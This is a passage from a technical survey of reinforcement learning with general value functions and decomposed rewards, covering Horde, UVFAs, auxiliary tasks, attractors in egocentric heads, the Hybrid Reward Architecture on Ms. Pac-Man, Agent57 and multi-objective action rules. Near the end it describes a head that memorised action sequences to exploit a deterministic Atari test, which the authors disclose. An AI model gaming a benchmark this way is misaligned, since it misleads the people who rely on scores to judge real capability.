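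In the next experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours, while eight learners each trained a policy to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight policies were close to optimal when they later controlled the robot. Learning one policy by itself took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight in turn would have taken about twice as long as learning them together. In the last experiment, the robot drove at random for 8.5 hours. The policy learned from this data typically turned the robot to face a lamp and drove straight to it.

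These experiments used at most eight learners, with settings chosen for each task. Two later studies tested the approach on a larger scale. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) had the robot follow the walls of its pen while it predicted all 53 of its sensors and 487 of its features, each at four time scales. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2018) describes work, first presented in 2012, that returned to off-policy learning by predicting the effects of policies the robot was not following.

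| | Modayil and colleagues | White and colleagues, first test | White and colleagues, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 2,160 | 795 | 1,000 |
| Assumed policies | 1, the robot's own | 5 | 1,000 |
| Time scales | 0.1 to 8 seconds | 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | 0.1 to 2 seconds |
| Computing time per 100 ms step | 55 ms | 45 ms | 85 ms |
| Accuracy check | best possible offline solution | actual outcomes in test runs | an error estimated from the training data |

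Modayil and colleagues give the strongest evidence that these predictions are accurate. Their robot did most of its learning in the first 30 minutes. By the end of the run, its eight-second prediction for a light sensor was almost as accurate as the best prediction that could be computed afterwards from the same features. The prediction rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the light faded.

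In their first test, White and colleagues interrupted the robot's random behaviour about every five seconds, made it repeat one action for five seconds, and compared the result with the predictions. After 7.3 hours, the average squared error was below the variance of the outcomes, so the predictions were better than a constant guess. None of the learners diverged, although some had in earlier runs with higher learning rates.

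The robot never followed any of the 1,000 policies in the second test, so White and colleagues could not compare those predictions with real outcomes. They instead tracked the part of the TD error that the features could still explain. In a smaller run, this measure had risen and fallen roughly with the real error, but it can reach zero while the predictions are still wrong if the features leave out something important. The second test therefore shows that learning at this scale is fast enough, but it is weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate.

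### Choosing actions that help many predictions

Random behaviour is also a slow way to collect data. Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024), in *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, propose an algorithm called GVFExplorer, which chooses more often the actions whose returns vary most. If $M_i(s,a)$ is the variance of the return for the i-th GVF, the robot's behaviour becomes

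$$\mu(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \sqrt{\sum_i \pi_i(a\mid s)^2\,M_i(s,a)}$$

Suppose there is one GVF, its assumed policy picks left and right equally often, and the variance of the return is 1 for left and 9 for right. The standard deviations are 1 and 3, and multiplying each by the policy's probability of 0.5 gives 0.5 and 1.5, so the robot should go right 75% of the time. Actions with more variable returns need more samples. A second network learns the variances by TD learning. In effect, each variance is another GVF, with the squared TD error as its cumulant and γ² as its continuation.

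GVFExplorer was compared with simpler strategies, such as following each assumed policy in turn for an episode. On a simulated 20-by-20 grid with two policies and two signals, the average squared error was 0.47 for taking turns and 0.04 for GVFExplorer. With 40 GVFs, the gap was proportionally smaller, at 2.35 against 1.66.

GVFExplorer was slower than taking turns among the assumed policies when those policies already led fairly directly to the places that mattered. Very coarse features made its variance estimates poor, so acting uniformly at random worked better. Jain and colleagues haven't tested signals of very different sizes. Multiplying a signal by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so one large signal could dominate the robot's behaviour unless someone rescales it.

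### Goals as inputs

Horde needs a separate set of weights for every question. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues introduced the *universal value function approximator* (UVFA), which also takes a description of the goal as input. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a design in which one function turns the state and action into a list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and a third combines the two lists into a value. Similar goals then get similar values, so the network can estimate values for a goal it has never trained on. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) presents a version that chooses between skills as well as actions. After training on 25 goals in three rooms, it could also reach goals in a fourth room.

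The drawback is that each update covers only the goals given as input. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) return to one output per goal with a method called LEO, which they describe as a Horde with learned shared features. They tested it on Craftax, a survival game, with 512 goals ranging from collecting one piece of wood to making a diamond pickaxe. LEO updates all 512 after every step and was only 34% slower than learning about one goal. Running a UVFA-style network once for each goal was 264 times slower than LEO.

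LEO did much better than UVFA-style agents on many hard goals but often worse on easy ones, probably because its network has to spread its capacity over every goal. Matthews and colleagues got better results by training both kinds of network together. For example, the LEO network learned early to collect coal, though badly. Its occasional successes gave the UVFA network enough examples to learn a strong policy, while a UVFA network trained alone never collected any coal. On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, LEO alone did not beat the best UVFA-style agents.

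### Why a prediction is not a drive

A robot that accurately predicts collisions does not necessarily avoid them. Suppose one head predicts three bumps for driving forward and none for turning, but the robot chooses actions only by their delivery value. It will still drive forward if that has the higher delivery value. In the earlier reward equation, the bump head has a component weight of 0. Even a learner with its own policy, such as the one that found the lamp, does not affect the robot's actions until a designer gives it control. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they only suggested ways to use the predictions.

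Some GVFs have no connection to action. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to predict when a machine will break down. The cumulant is 1 for every cycle the machine survives, and the continuation is 1 until it fails, so the total is the number of cycles it has left. Each type of failure has another GVF, whose cumulant is 1 if the machine fails in that way and whose value is the probability of that failure.

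TD learning helps here because many maintenance records are fragments that end before anything breaks. If one fragment shows a machine going from condition A to condition B in one cycle, and other records suggest that machines in condition B last another 40 cycles, then a machine in condition A has about 41 left. Ordinary supervised learning requires the failure time of the machine in the fragment. On simulated jet engines from a NASA benchmark, Yan and colleagues measured the average error as a fraction of an engine's life. For the hardest set of engines, with full records, the error was 0.201 for TD learning and 0.218 for a supervised network of the same design. With a tenth of the data, cut into anonymous fragments, it was 0.244 for TD learning and 0.618 for the supervised network.

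### How predictions can affect behaviour

The most direct way to use a prediction is to make it an input to whatever chooses the actions. For example, a simple rule could make the robot brake whenever its predicted stopping time comes close to its predicted time to impact, which is roughly how Sutton and colleagues suggest combining the two predictions. White and colleagues' version of Horde can use the previous step's predictions as features. An agent can also compute its action values from GVFs, as van Seijen and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent does with predictions about reaching particular places in the maze.

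A prediction can also change behaviour when nothing uses its output, because training a head changes any layers it shares with the policy. A prediction learned to shape these shared layers is called an *auxiliary task*. The best-known example is UNREAL, from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) by Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues. Some of its heads learn the value of changing the pixels in different parts of the screen as much as possible. The agent never acts on these values, but learning them trains the shared layers to represent things the agent can affect, even when rewards are rare. On a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, UNREAL learned about ten times faster on average than the previous best agent. It also had two other auxiliary tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the pixel heads alone.

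Jaderberg and colleagues chose the pixel signals by hand. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) describes a way to learn the questions instead. The agent trains on the current GVFs, and an outer learning process then adjusts their definitions in the direction that would have made that training more useful for the main task. *Auxiliary task discovery through generate-and-test* (2022) takes a simpler approach, in which a program proposes tasks and measures how useful each one is. This worked better than using no auxiliary tasks, though that is a fairly weak comparison. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies automatic discovery to a trading agent. Discovered questions, like learned reward components, have no labels.

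Designers can block this route when they only want to observe the agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes small prediction heads added to OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions at Dota 2. The heads predicted the chance of winning, each hero's final wealth rank within the team, and which enemy buildings a hero would soon help to destroy. Most games were far longer than the 30-second segments used in training. When a segment didn't include the true answer, the researchers trained the head towards its own prediction at the end of the segment, much as in TD learning. For most of these heads, they stopped the training signal from reaching the rest of the network. The wealth head still affected play, because a hand-written script used it to decide which hero should buy items for the team.

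### Penalising changes in what an agent could achieve

Predictions can also restrain an agent. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli address side effects, meaning damage that the reward doesn't mention. Their agent learns Q-values for several auxiliary rewards that nobody wants it to pursue. Each value measures how well the agent could do if it switched to that reward. The agent then loses reward for any action that changes these values, compared with doing nothing (∅). Published versions scale the penalty differently, and a simple one for n auxiliary rewards is

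$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

For example, suppose a robot can save time by pushing a box into a corner, where it will be stuck for good. Three auxiliary values are 5, 4 and 6 if the robot does nothing, 5, 1 and 6 if it pushes the box, and 5, 4 and 5.7 if it walks round. Compared with doing nothing, the average change is 1 for pushing and 0.1 for walking round. With λ at 0.5, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.05, so walking round is better unless pushing earns at least 0.45 more task reward. The robot still pushes the box if λ is too small and does nothing if λ is too large. The penalty also applies to increases in these values, which discourages the agent from gaining abilities that its task doesn't require.

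In small grid worlds, agents trained this way finished their tasks without trapping the box, and in another test the agent left its off-switch working. The auxiliary rewards were random, so they contained no information about what the designers cared about. They may work because an irreversible change tends to affect the agent's ability to achieve many different goals, including random ones. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects in SafeLife, a much larger world based on Conway's Game of Life.

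The penalty covers only changes in how much of the chosen rewards the agent can expect to get. If none of the auxiliary values depends on a vase, the agent can break the vase without penalty. The method also works only if doing nothing is harmless, which is true for a robot standing in a warehouse but not for a car on a motorway.

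## Which future behaviour each head assumes

A general value function can be defined for any policy, because its prediction is not combined with others. But if an agent chooses actions by summing the outputs of several value heads, and each head assumes a different policy, the total may describe a future that no policy could produce. The assumed policy is therefore the main design choice in an agent with several heads.

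It enters through the learning target, the number that each update moves a prediction towards. When an action leads to a new state s′ and earns $r_i$ for component i, the target is $r_i$ plus the discounted value of s′, and that value depends on what the agent does next. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, compare three assumptions:

- *Egocentric*: the agent will do whatever is best for this head alone.

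$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

- *Agnostic*: the agent will act at random, choosing each of its |A| actions equally often.

$$y_i=r_i+\frac{\gamma}{|A|}\sum_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

- *Empathic*: the agent will take the action a* with the highest combined value.

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a^*),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_j w_jQ_j(s',a')$$

For example, an agent with a food head and a damage head might have these values in the new state:

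| Action | Food | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Right | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The agent will go right, so the new state is worth 4 to it. The empathic targets use 4 for food and 0 for damage, which is correct. The agnostic targets use the averages, 7 and −4, and their total of 3 is correct for an agent that goes left or right with equal probability. The egocentric targets use 10 for food, which requires going left, and 0 for damage, which requires going right, so neither action can achieve their total of 10.

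### Values that are too high where heads disagree

The egocentric error always has the same sign. For any single head, no action can be worth more than that head's best action. If no component weight is negative, adding up over the heads gives

$$\max_{a'}\sum_j w_jQ_j(s',a')\;\le\;\sum_j w_j\max_{a'}Q_j(s',a')$$

Q-learning on the summed reward would use the left side, and the egocentric heads together use the right side. The two sides are equal only if one action is best for every head; otherwise, the values are too high. The error also spreads to earlier states, because their targets depend on the values of later states.

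Inflated values do harm when they change which action looks best. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can take one goal, take another, or wait. If each goal is worth 1, taking either one ends the episode, and γ is 0.9, the egocentric heads learn these values:

| Action | Head for goal 1 | Head for goal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
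| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The first 0.9 is correct if the agent takes goal 1 on the next step, and the second is correct if it takes goal 2, but it can't do both. Instead, the agent waits, and because its values are the same on the next step, it waits again and never earns any reward. This happens whenever γ times the sum of the two rewards is greater than the larger reward. If the rewards are equal, any γ above 0.5 is enough. If they are 3 and 1, γ has to be above 0.75.

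Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose between food and water. A coin toss would save the donkey, whose options are equally good, but the agent has no tie to break because waiting has the highest score.

They call such a state an *attractor*. In an attractor, the best available action has a lower total than losing one turn would have:

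$$\max_a\sum_j w_jQ_j(s,a)\;<\;\gamma\sum_j w_j\max_aQ_j(s,a)$$

An agent with egocentric heads stays in an attractor if it has an action that keeps it there. If it can't stand still, it may wander among several attractors without reaching any goal.

Attractors also occur in tasks that continue after the first goal. Imagine an agent in a grid with a wall directly to its south and a fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Every fruit is worth 1. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two, while bumping into the wall leaves all three distances as they were. The egocentric totals are

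$$Q(\text{wall})=3\gamma^2=2.43,\qquad Q(\text{any fruit})=\gamma+2\gamma^3=2.358$$

with γ = 0.9, so the agent bumps into the wall forever. The same thing happens for any γ between 0.5 and 1. Fetching the three fruits one after another is really worth γ + γ⁵ + γ⁹, or about 1.88. Both totals are above that, and the higher one belongs to the action that earns nothing.

### Conditions that rule attractors out

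Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot occur if, for every head, no action is worse than losing a turn:

$$Q_i(s,a)\;\ge\;\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')$$

Some scheduling problems satisfy this condition. Spending a turn on job A doesn't change the progress of job B, so it delays job B by only one turn. Navigation doesn't satisfy the condition, because a step away from a goal delays reaching it by two turns, one to take the step and one to undo it. The two-goal example doesn't satisfy it either, because taking one goal permanently removes the other.

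A second result covers some navigation tasks. A state cannot be an attractor if moves have certain outcomes, the agent can undo any move with another, no reward is negative, and

$$\gamma\le\frac{1}{|A|-1}$$

With four directions of movement, γ can be at most 1/3. The limit is a little looser in practice, because the agent gets stuck at an attractor only if some action keeps it there. In a maze, that action is moving into a wall, so at most three directions can have goals in them. The limit then rises to 1/(|A| − 2), or 1/2, which agrees with the three-fruit example.

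A discount factor of 1/3 makes distant rewards almost disappear. With ten steps of delay, a fruit worth 1 has a value of 0.35 at γ = 0.9 but only about 0.00002 at γ = 1/3. An agent without attractors keeps making progress towards some goal while it can, but it can still be suboptimal, because it may take the goals in a poor order.

### Assuming random behaviour

Agnostic heads all assume the same random policy, so the linear identity holds and their weighted sum is exactly the value of the summed reward under that policy. Attractors cannot arise because the targets contain no maxima. In the two-goal example, an agent that picks among its three actions at random has an expected return of about 0.95. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, while taking a goal is worth 1, so an agent acting on these values takes a goal.

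Only the prediction assumes random behaviour. The agent still takes the action with the highest total, which does at least as well as acting at random but may be far from optimal, particularly near danger. Laroche and colleagues mention a bridge as something such an agent would avoid. Suppose the bridge is three cells long, a treasure worth 10 lies at the far end, and a step to either side is a fall that costs 10. An agent that walks straight across always gets the treasure. An agent that moves at random after stepping onto the first cell reaches the treasure about 2% of the time, falls about 71% of the time, and otherwise ends up back where it started. Ignoring discounting, the agnostic heads value that first step at about −7, so the agent stays off the bridge.

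Assuming random future behaviour does much less harm in a maze with little danger. A random walker tends to reach nearby things sooner than distant ones, so the values still rise toward a reward. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised to find that acting on these values produced good behaviour in many navigation tasks.

### Assuming what the agent will do

The empathic target removes the contradiction between the heads without assuming that the agent is careless. Multiplying each head's target by its weight and adding up gives

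$$\sum_j w_jy_j=r+\gamma\sum_j w_jQ_j(s',a^*)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_j w_jQ_j(s',a')$$

where r is the summed reward. The second step works because a* is by definition the action that maximises the total. The result is the ordinary Q-learning target for the summed reward. In the first version of their paper, Laroche and colleagues prove that the match holds update by update. If every head receives the full state, the heads' corrections add up to the one correction that a single Q-learning agent would make. In the two-goal example, one head's value for waiting becomes 0.9 and the other's becomes 0, so taking a goal wins by 1 to 0.9.

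Russell and Zimdars published the main result in 2003 for a design they called *Q-decomposition*, in which each subagent has its own reward and learning process. The subagents send their Q-values for every possible action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. The whole agent reaches the globally optimal policy if the subagents learn by Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if they learn by Q-learning.

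In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain that Q-learning updates each subagent as though its own highest-valued action came next, although no subagent controls the next action. Sarsa avoids this mistake because it is on-policy. It also counts exploratory moves, so the guarantee holds only if exploration fades out during training. Simpkins and Isbell add that Q-decomposition is equivalent to GM-Sarsa, which Sprague and Ballard published in the same year as Q-decomposition.

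Russell and Zimdars named the Q-learning error the *illusion of control*. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites this error and the attractor problem as reasons to train every subagent on the arbitrator's policy. SAC-D achieves the same in an actor-critic by using a shared next action in its targets.

Other designers accept the error for the sake of simplicity. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that solve a small problem for each of the other parties they must deal with, as if it were the only one, and then combine the values. It notes that splitting the reward this way can fall short of the optimum but has worked well in practice.

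### When a head receives only part of the state

The guarantee for the empathic target requires every head to receive the full state. But separate heads are more efficient mainly because each can receive only part of it. In Simpkins and Isbell's example, a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf, and the food head receives only the positions of the rabbit and the food.

The rabbit's next move depends on the wolf. Suppose the rabbit is next to food worth 1. If the wolf is far away, the rabbit eats at once, and the food head should predict 1. If the wolf is close, the rabbit flees and eats five steps later, so with γ = 0.9 the food head should predict 0.59. The food head sees the same state in both cases, so it can learn only an average. That average is 0.96 if the wolf is close in a tenth of these cases and 0.80 if it is close in half of them.

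Neither average is right in either situation, and the averages can also change. How often the wolf is close depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the total, which depends on the food head's prediction, so a change in that prediction can change the target the head was learning. Laroche and colleagues explain the problem using the derivation above. A head that sees only part of the state can only estimate a*, and if different heads use different estimates, their targets no longer add up to the maximum of the total. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that learning converges in this case, or that it converges to the best policy.

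Egocentric and agnostic heads don't have this problem, because the policies they assume don't depend on the other heads. Each head's predictions converge as long as its partial state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next partial state. A fruit head in a maze meets this condition with only the agent's position as its partial state. The values these two methods learn can still be wrong for the agent. The third method is designed to learn the right values but isn't guaranteed to reach them.

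### Pac-Boy

The egocentric target is also easy for a network to learn. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with five fruits. The true value of a position depends on the best of 120 possible orders for collecting the fruits. The egocentric value is the sum of γ raised to the distance of each fruit, because every head assumes that its own fruit comes next. Agents with perfect knowledge of the true values collected the fruits much faster than agents with perfect egocentric values. But when a network was trained on the correct values for only 1,000 positions, the egocentric values were the easiest to learn. They were easier even when the network predicted only their sum, and a separate output for each fruit made learning faster still. Performance fell sharply as γ approached 1 and attractors appeared.

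The main experiment used Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions and two ghosts that wander at random. At the start, each of the other 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives −10. The game ends when the player eats the last fruit or after 300 steps. The best possible average score is 37.5, and random play scores about −80.

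There are about 10²⁸ possible states, far too many for a table. The divided agents had a head for each fruit position, with 76 states, and a head for each ghost, with 76² = 5,776 states, so each head could use an exact table. Laroche and colleagues compared four such agents with two single-value agents. One was a linear Q-learner that received the same inputs as the heads. The other was DQN, a deep Q-learning agent that received an image of the maze.

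| Agent | γ | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.4 | near-optimal |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | goes to the middle of the maze and stops; barely better than the linear Q-learner |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | collects many fruits but rarely all of them |
| Empathic | 0.9 | near-optimal, with some trouble collecting the last fruits |
| DQN | not given | far from optimal, and ghosts sometimes catch it |

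The second agent left the middle only when a ghost came too close, and it then dodged perfectly. Its staying in the middle is an example of the attractor problem, which disappeared with γ = 0.4, below the practical limit of 1/2. The agent with γ = 0.4 trained slightly faster than the empathic one and finished its games about 20 turns sooner. Its short horizon did little harm because going for the nearest fruit is a good plan in this maze.

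The assumed policy also affects how strongly ghosts influence the agent. An egocentric ghost head assumes that the agent will do everything it can to escape, so a nearby ghost lowers the total very little and the agent can safely collect fruit beside it. An agnostic ghost head assumes that the agent may wander into the ghost from several cells away, so its penalty extends across much of the maze and can outweigh the last few fruits.

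The advantage of a low γ disappeared once the rewards were noisy. Laroche and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 to every head's reward at every step. At γ = 0.4, a fruit that the agent will eat on its sixth move is worth 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, so even the smaller noise can hide it. At γ = 0.9, the same fruit is worth 0.59. The empathic agent with the larger noise still did better than the egocentric agent with the smaller noise.

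The empathic heads received only partial states, so the proof did not cover them. They still reached a near-optimal policy after 10 of the 50 training periods, or 200,000 steps, and Laroche and colleagues saw no run fail to converge. Pac-Boy is an easy case, though. Its ghosts move at random and its fruits stay still, so a fruit head loses little by leaving out the rest of the maze.

### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

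In 2017, van Seijen and colleagues published the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), the best-known agent of this kind. It has a head for each part of the reward and adds up the heads' values to choose an action. The researchers tried both egocentric and agnostic targets.

The undivided agent that HRA beat in the earlier fruit-collecting task was DQN. Both used the same network, with ten groups of outputs, one for each place where fruit could appear, and a fixed final layer that added them up. They differed only in where training applied the error. DQN compared the final sum with the total reward, while HRA compared each group with its own reward. Both learned from random behaviour. HRA did best with agnostic targets, and DQN did best with its ordinary ones.

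HRA then received more knowledge about the task in three stages. First, each head's input was reduced to the agent's position and whether the head's own fruit was present. This helped HRA but made DQN worse when it used the same reduced network. Second, the states after which a head could earn nothing more were marked, so that the network didn't have to learn that their value is 0. Each head's input was then a single active number for the agent's position, which makes the head equivalent to an exact table, and performance improved greatly. Third, GVFs for reaching each of the ten places replaced the fruit heads. These GVFs could learn on every pass, even when the place held no fruit.

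### Ms. Pac-Man

Ms. Pac-Man was then one of the harder games in the standard set of Atari tests. The player eats pellets worth 10 points each and avoids four ghosts. A power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, which lets the player eat them for extra points. Bonus fruits appear twice per level, and the game has four mazes.

HRA learned close to 1,800 GVFs for this game, one for each position it discovered in each maze. Each GVF predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how soon and how reliably a random walk from the player's current position and direction would reach the GVF's target position. Images of the game can show about 10⁷⁷ states, but a single GVF has only about 1,000, so HRA stored all the GVFs in tables.

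To value an action, the agent multiplies the GVF for each on-screen object's position by a weight for that type of object, then adds up the results. The weights were 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a bonus fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for an ordinary ghost. If the GVF for an ordinary ghost's position is 0.3 for moving left, that ghost adds −300 to the total for left. When the ghost moves, the agent switches to the GVF for its new position, so each GVF assumes that the ghost will stay where it is.

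An agent with only these heads tended to repeat the same bad route. The researchers added a head that gives each action a random value between 0 and 20 for the first 50 steps of a game, and another that favours actions the agent has rarely tried in its current position. Neither head predicts anything, but both are a convenient way to influence an aggregator that sums its heads' outputs.

With the random head in place, the score rose quickly to about 10,000 points and then started to fall. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values. As an illustration, a last pellet with a GVF value of 0.5 adds 5 to the total, while a distant ghost with a value of 0.02 subtracts 20. As the agent learned the ghost values more accurately, it finished levels less often. The agnostic assumption contributes to the problem, as it did in Pac-Boy, because a random walk from far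 away sometimes ends at the ghost.

Van Seijen and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the aggregator. They rescaled the combined value of all the point-scoring heads to lie between 0 and 1, and reduced the ghost multiplier to −10. The direction of the last pellet can then matter as much as the direction of fifty pellets, and the distant ghost subtracts only 0.2. The agent now finishes levels, although its total no longer estimates its future score.

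Researchers tested Atari agents in two ways. One was to let the game run for a short random time before the agent took over. Ms. Pac-Man begins with a pause longer than that, so every game started identically. The other was to start from random points in games that people had played. The results in 2017 were:

| Player | Fixed start | Start from human play |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, from pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
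| A3C, from object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier agents | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

A3C is an actor-critic with a single value. Van Seijen and colleagues trained it for 800 million frames, against about 150 million for HRA.

### How much came from hand-given knowledge

A program written for the game extracted the positions of the player, ghosts, fruit and pellets, so HRA did not learn from the screen. The researchers also specified which objects mattered, what each type was worth, and that an object's value comes from the GVF for its position. To check the effect of the extracted positions, they gave them to the second A3C agent too, and its scores hardly changed. Van Seijen and colleagues conclude that Ms. Pac-Man was difficult for ordinary agents because its value function is complex, not because they had to learn from pixels.

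The check doesn't cover HRA's other advantages. A3C still had to learn that ghosts are bad and pellets good, and that the same maze position matters in the same way whatever object is in it, while HRA had these facts built in. No Ms. Pac-Man experiment tests HRA without this knowledge, so the gap between 2,423 and 25,304 reflects both the separate heads and the built-in knowledge. The fruit task gives cleaner evidence for the heads alone, because the basic version of HRA beat DQN with the same network and inputs, but adding knowledge brought further large gains there too. Van Seijen and colleagues regard the ability to add such knowledge as a strength of the design, since a designer can specify what is relevant to each head, while a single value function depends on everything at once.

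### The head that memorised the game

In a final experiment, van Seijen and colleagues added a head that records the sequence of actions whenever the agent completes a level without losing a life. When the same level comes up again, the head gives the recorded action a value so high that it outweighs all the others. With this head, the agent reached 999,990 points in fewer than 3,000 games. This is the highest possible score, because the counter returns to 0 at a million. The highest human score they cite is 266,330.

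This works only because the simulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same ghost movements. Van Seijen and colleagues openly describe the experiment as exploiting the fixed-start test, and they left the memorising head out of the agent that scored 25,304 and 23,770. Adding up heads does not prevent one head with very large values from dominating, and in this experiment a head that predicts nothing completely controlled the agent's behaviour.

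### What single-value agents scored later

HRA's scores were exceptional in 2017, but agents with a single value function overtook them within a few years. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead before each move. MuZero scored 243,401 on Ms. Pac-Man with the usual start and 230,650 from human starting points, about ten times HRA's results. Nobody gave it object positions or point values. The same paper lists 42,282 for R2D2, a Q-learning agent without look-ahead. (It also gives a human score of 6,952 for the usual start, less than half the figure in the HRA paper. HRA is above both.)

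These agents did not have to rely on memorised routes. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) retrained MuZero with "sticky actions", where the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. A memorised sequence of moves soon goes wrong under this rule, but MuZero's average score across the Atari games hardly changed.

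MuZero's highest scores took much more training than HRA had. A comparison at 200 million steps is closer to the amount HRA had, although the test conditions are not identical. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports scores at 200 million steps of 51,310 for MuZero, 24,079 for Dreamer (another agent that learns a model) and 7,041 for PPO. So a general agent that learns from the screen can now match or beat HRA with a similar amount of experience, which means separate heads and built-in knowledge are only one way to make Ms. Pac-Man manageable.

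### Separate values with a shared future

Separate values also appeared in one of the strongest Atari agents of that period, this time with the empathic target. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, describe the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games. It has one network for the value of the game's own reward and another for the value of a novelty reward, and it adds them with a weight β:

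$$Q(s,a)=Q^e(s,a)+\beta\,Q^i(s,a)$$

Both networks learn about the policy that maximises this total. The agent trains with 32 combinations of β and the discount factor, from purely score-seeking to very exploratory, and chooses among them as it learns.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that, under simple gradient descent, training the two values separately is equivalent to training one value on the summed reward. The split keeps the same objective but changes how well real networks can learn, because each network can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward.

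One test used an empty 15-by-15 room containing one coin, which is worth 1 and ends the episode. A score-seeking policy should walk straight to the coin, while an exploratory one should avoid it and visit every other cell. When a single network represented both policies, the score-seeking policy increasingly failed to collect the coin as the weight on the novelty reward grew. Using two networks worked across a much wider range of weights. Removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowered its performance by more than 20% on ten especially difficult Atari games. In Surround, where capturing the opponent also sends the player back to the start, an earlier version of the agent played no better than chance with one network and nearly perfectly with two.

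## How separate values are combined into one choice

Agent57 adds up its separate values, as do most of the agents described so far, but there are other ways to combine them. Separate values rarely rank the actions by themselves. One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. For the delivery robot, driving fast is best for deliveries, charging is best for the battery and for avoiding collisions, and driving slowly is a compromise, so none of the three dominates another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that such values only partially order the options. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several rewards, therefore often assume a *utility function* that turns a list of values into one number.

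### Rules for choosing an action

The choice of rule can change what the robot does, even when its predictions stay the same:

| Rule | Fast | Slow | Charge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Values for delivery, collision, battery* | 10, −6, −1 | 7, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 2 | |
| Weighted sum, every weight 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Slow |
| Collision floor of −2, then highest total | barred | 5 | 4 | Slow |
| Number of targets met (delivery 5, collision −2, battery −1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | Slow |
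| Strict priority, collision first | −6 | −1 | 0 | Charge |
| Worst component | −6 | −1 | 0 | Charge |

If driving fast earned 13 for deliveries instead of 10, its total would be 6 and the agent would choose it under the weighted sum. Under the collision floor, no delivery value could make up for its collision value of −6. The floor needs a fallback for when every action fails it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a version in which the agent then maximises the component that is below its floor. A floor on a Q-value also limits only the average, so it treats a certain bump with a reward of −1 the same as a 1% chance of a crash with a reward of −100.

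Strict priority, also called *lexicographic* ordering, uses the second component only to break ties in the first. Learned values almost never tie exactly, so the collision head's values would determine nearly every choice unless the designer treated small differences as ties. For example, the robot would still charge even if driving slowly had a collision value of only −0.001.

The worst-component rule ignores everything except the lowest value. A robot that switched itself off and scored 0 on all three components would tie with one that charged and later made a delivery. The generalised Gini function is less extreme. It sorts the values from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) discusses it as a way to be fair to several people. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the robot charges, because charging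 scores 1.0 and driving slowly scores 0.6. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, driving slowly scores 1.4 and charging scores 1.2, so the robot drives slowly.

### Units and weights

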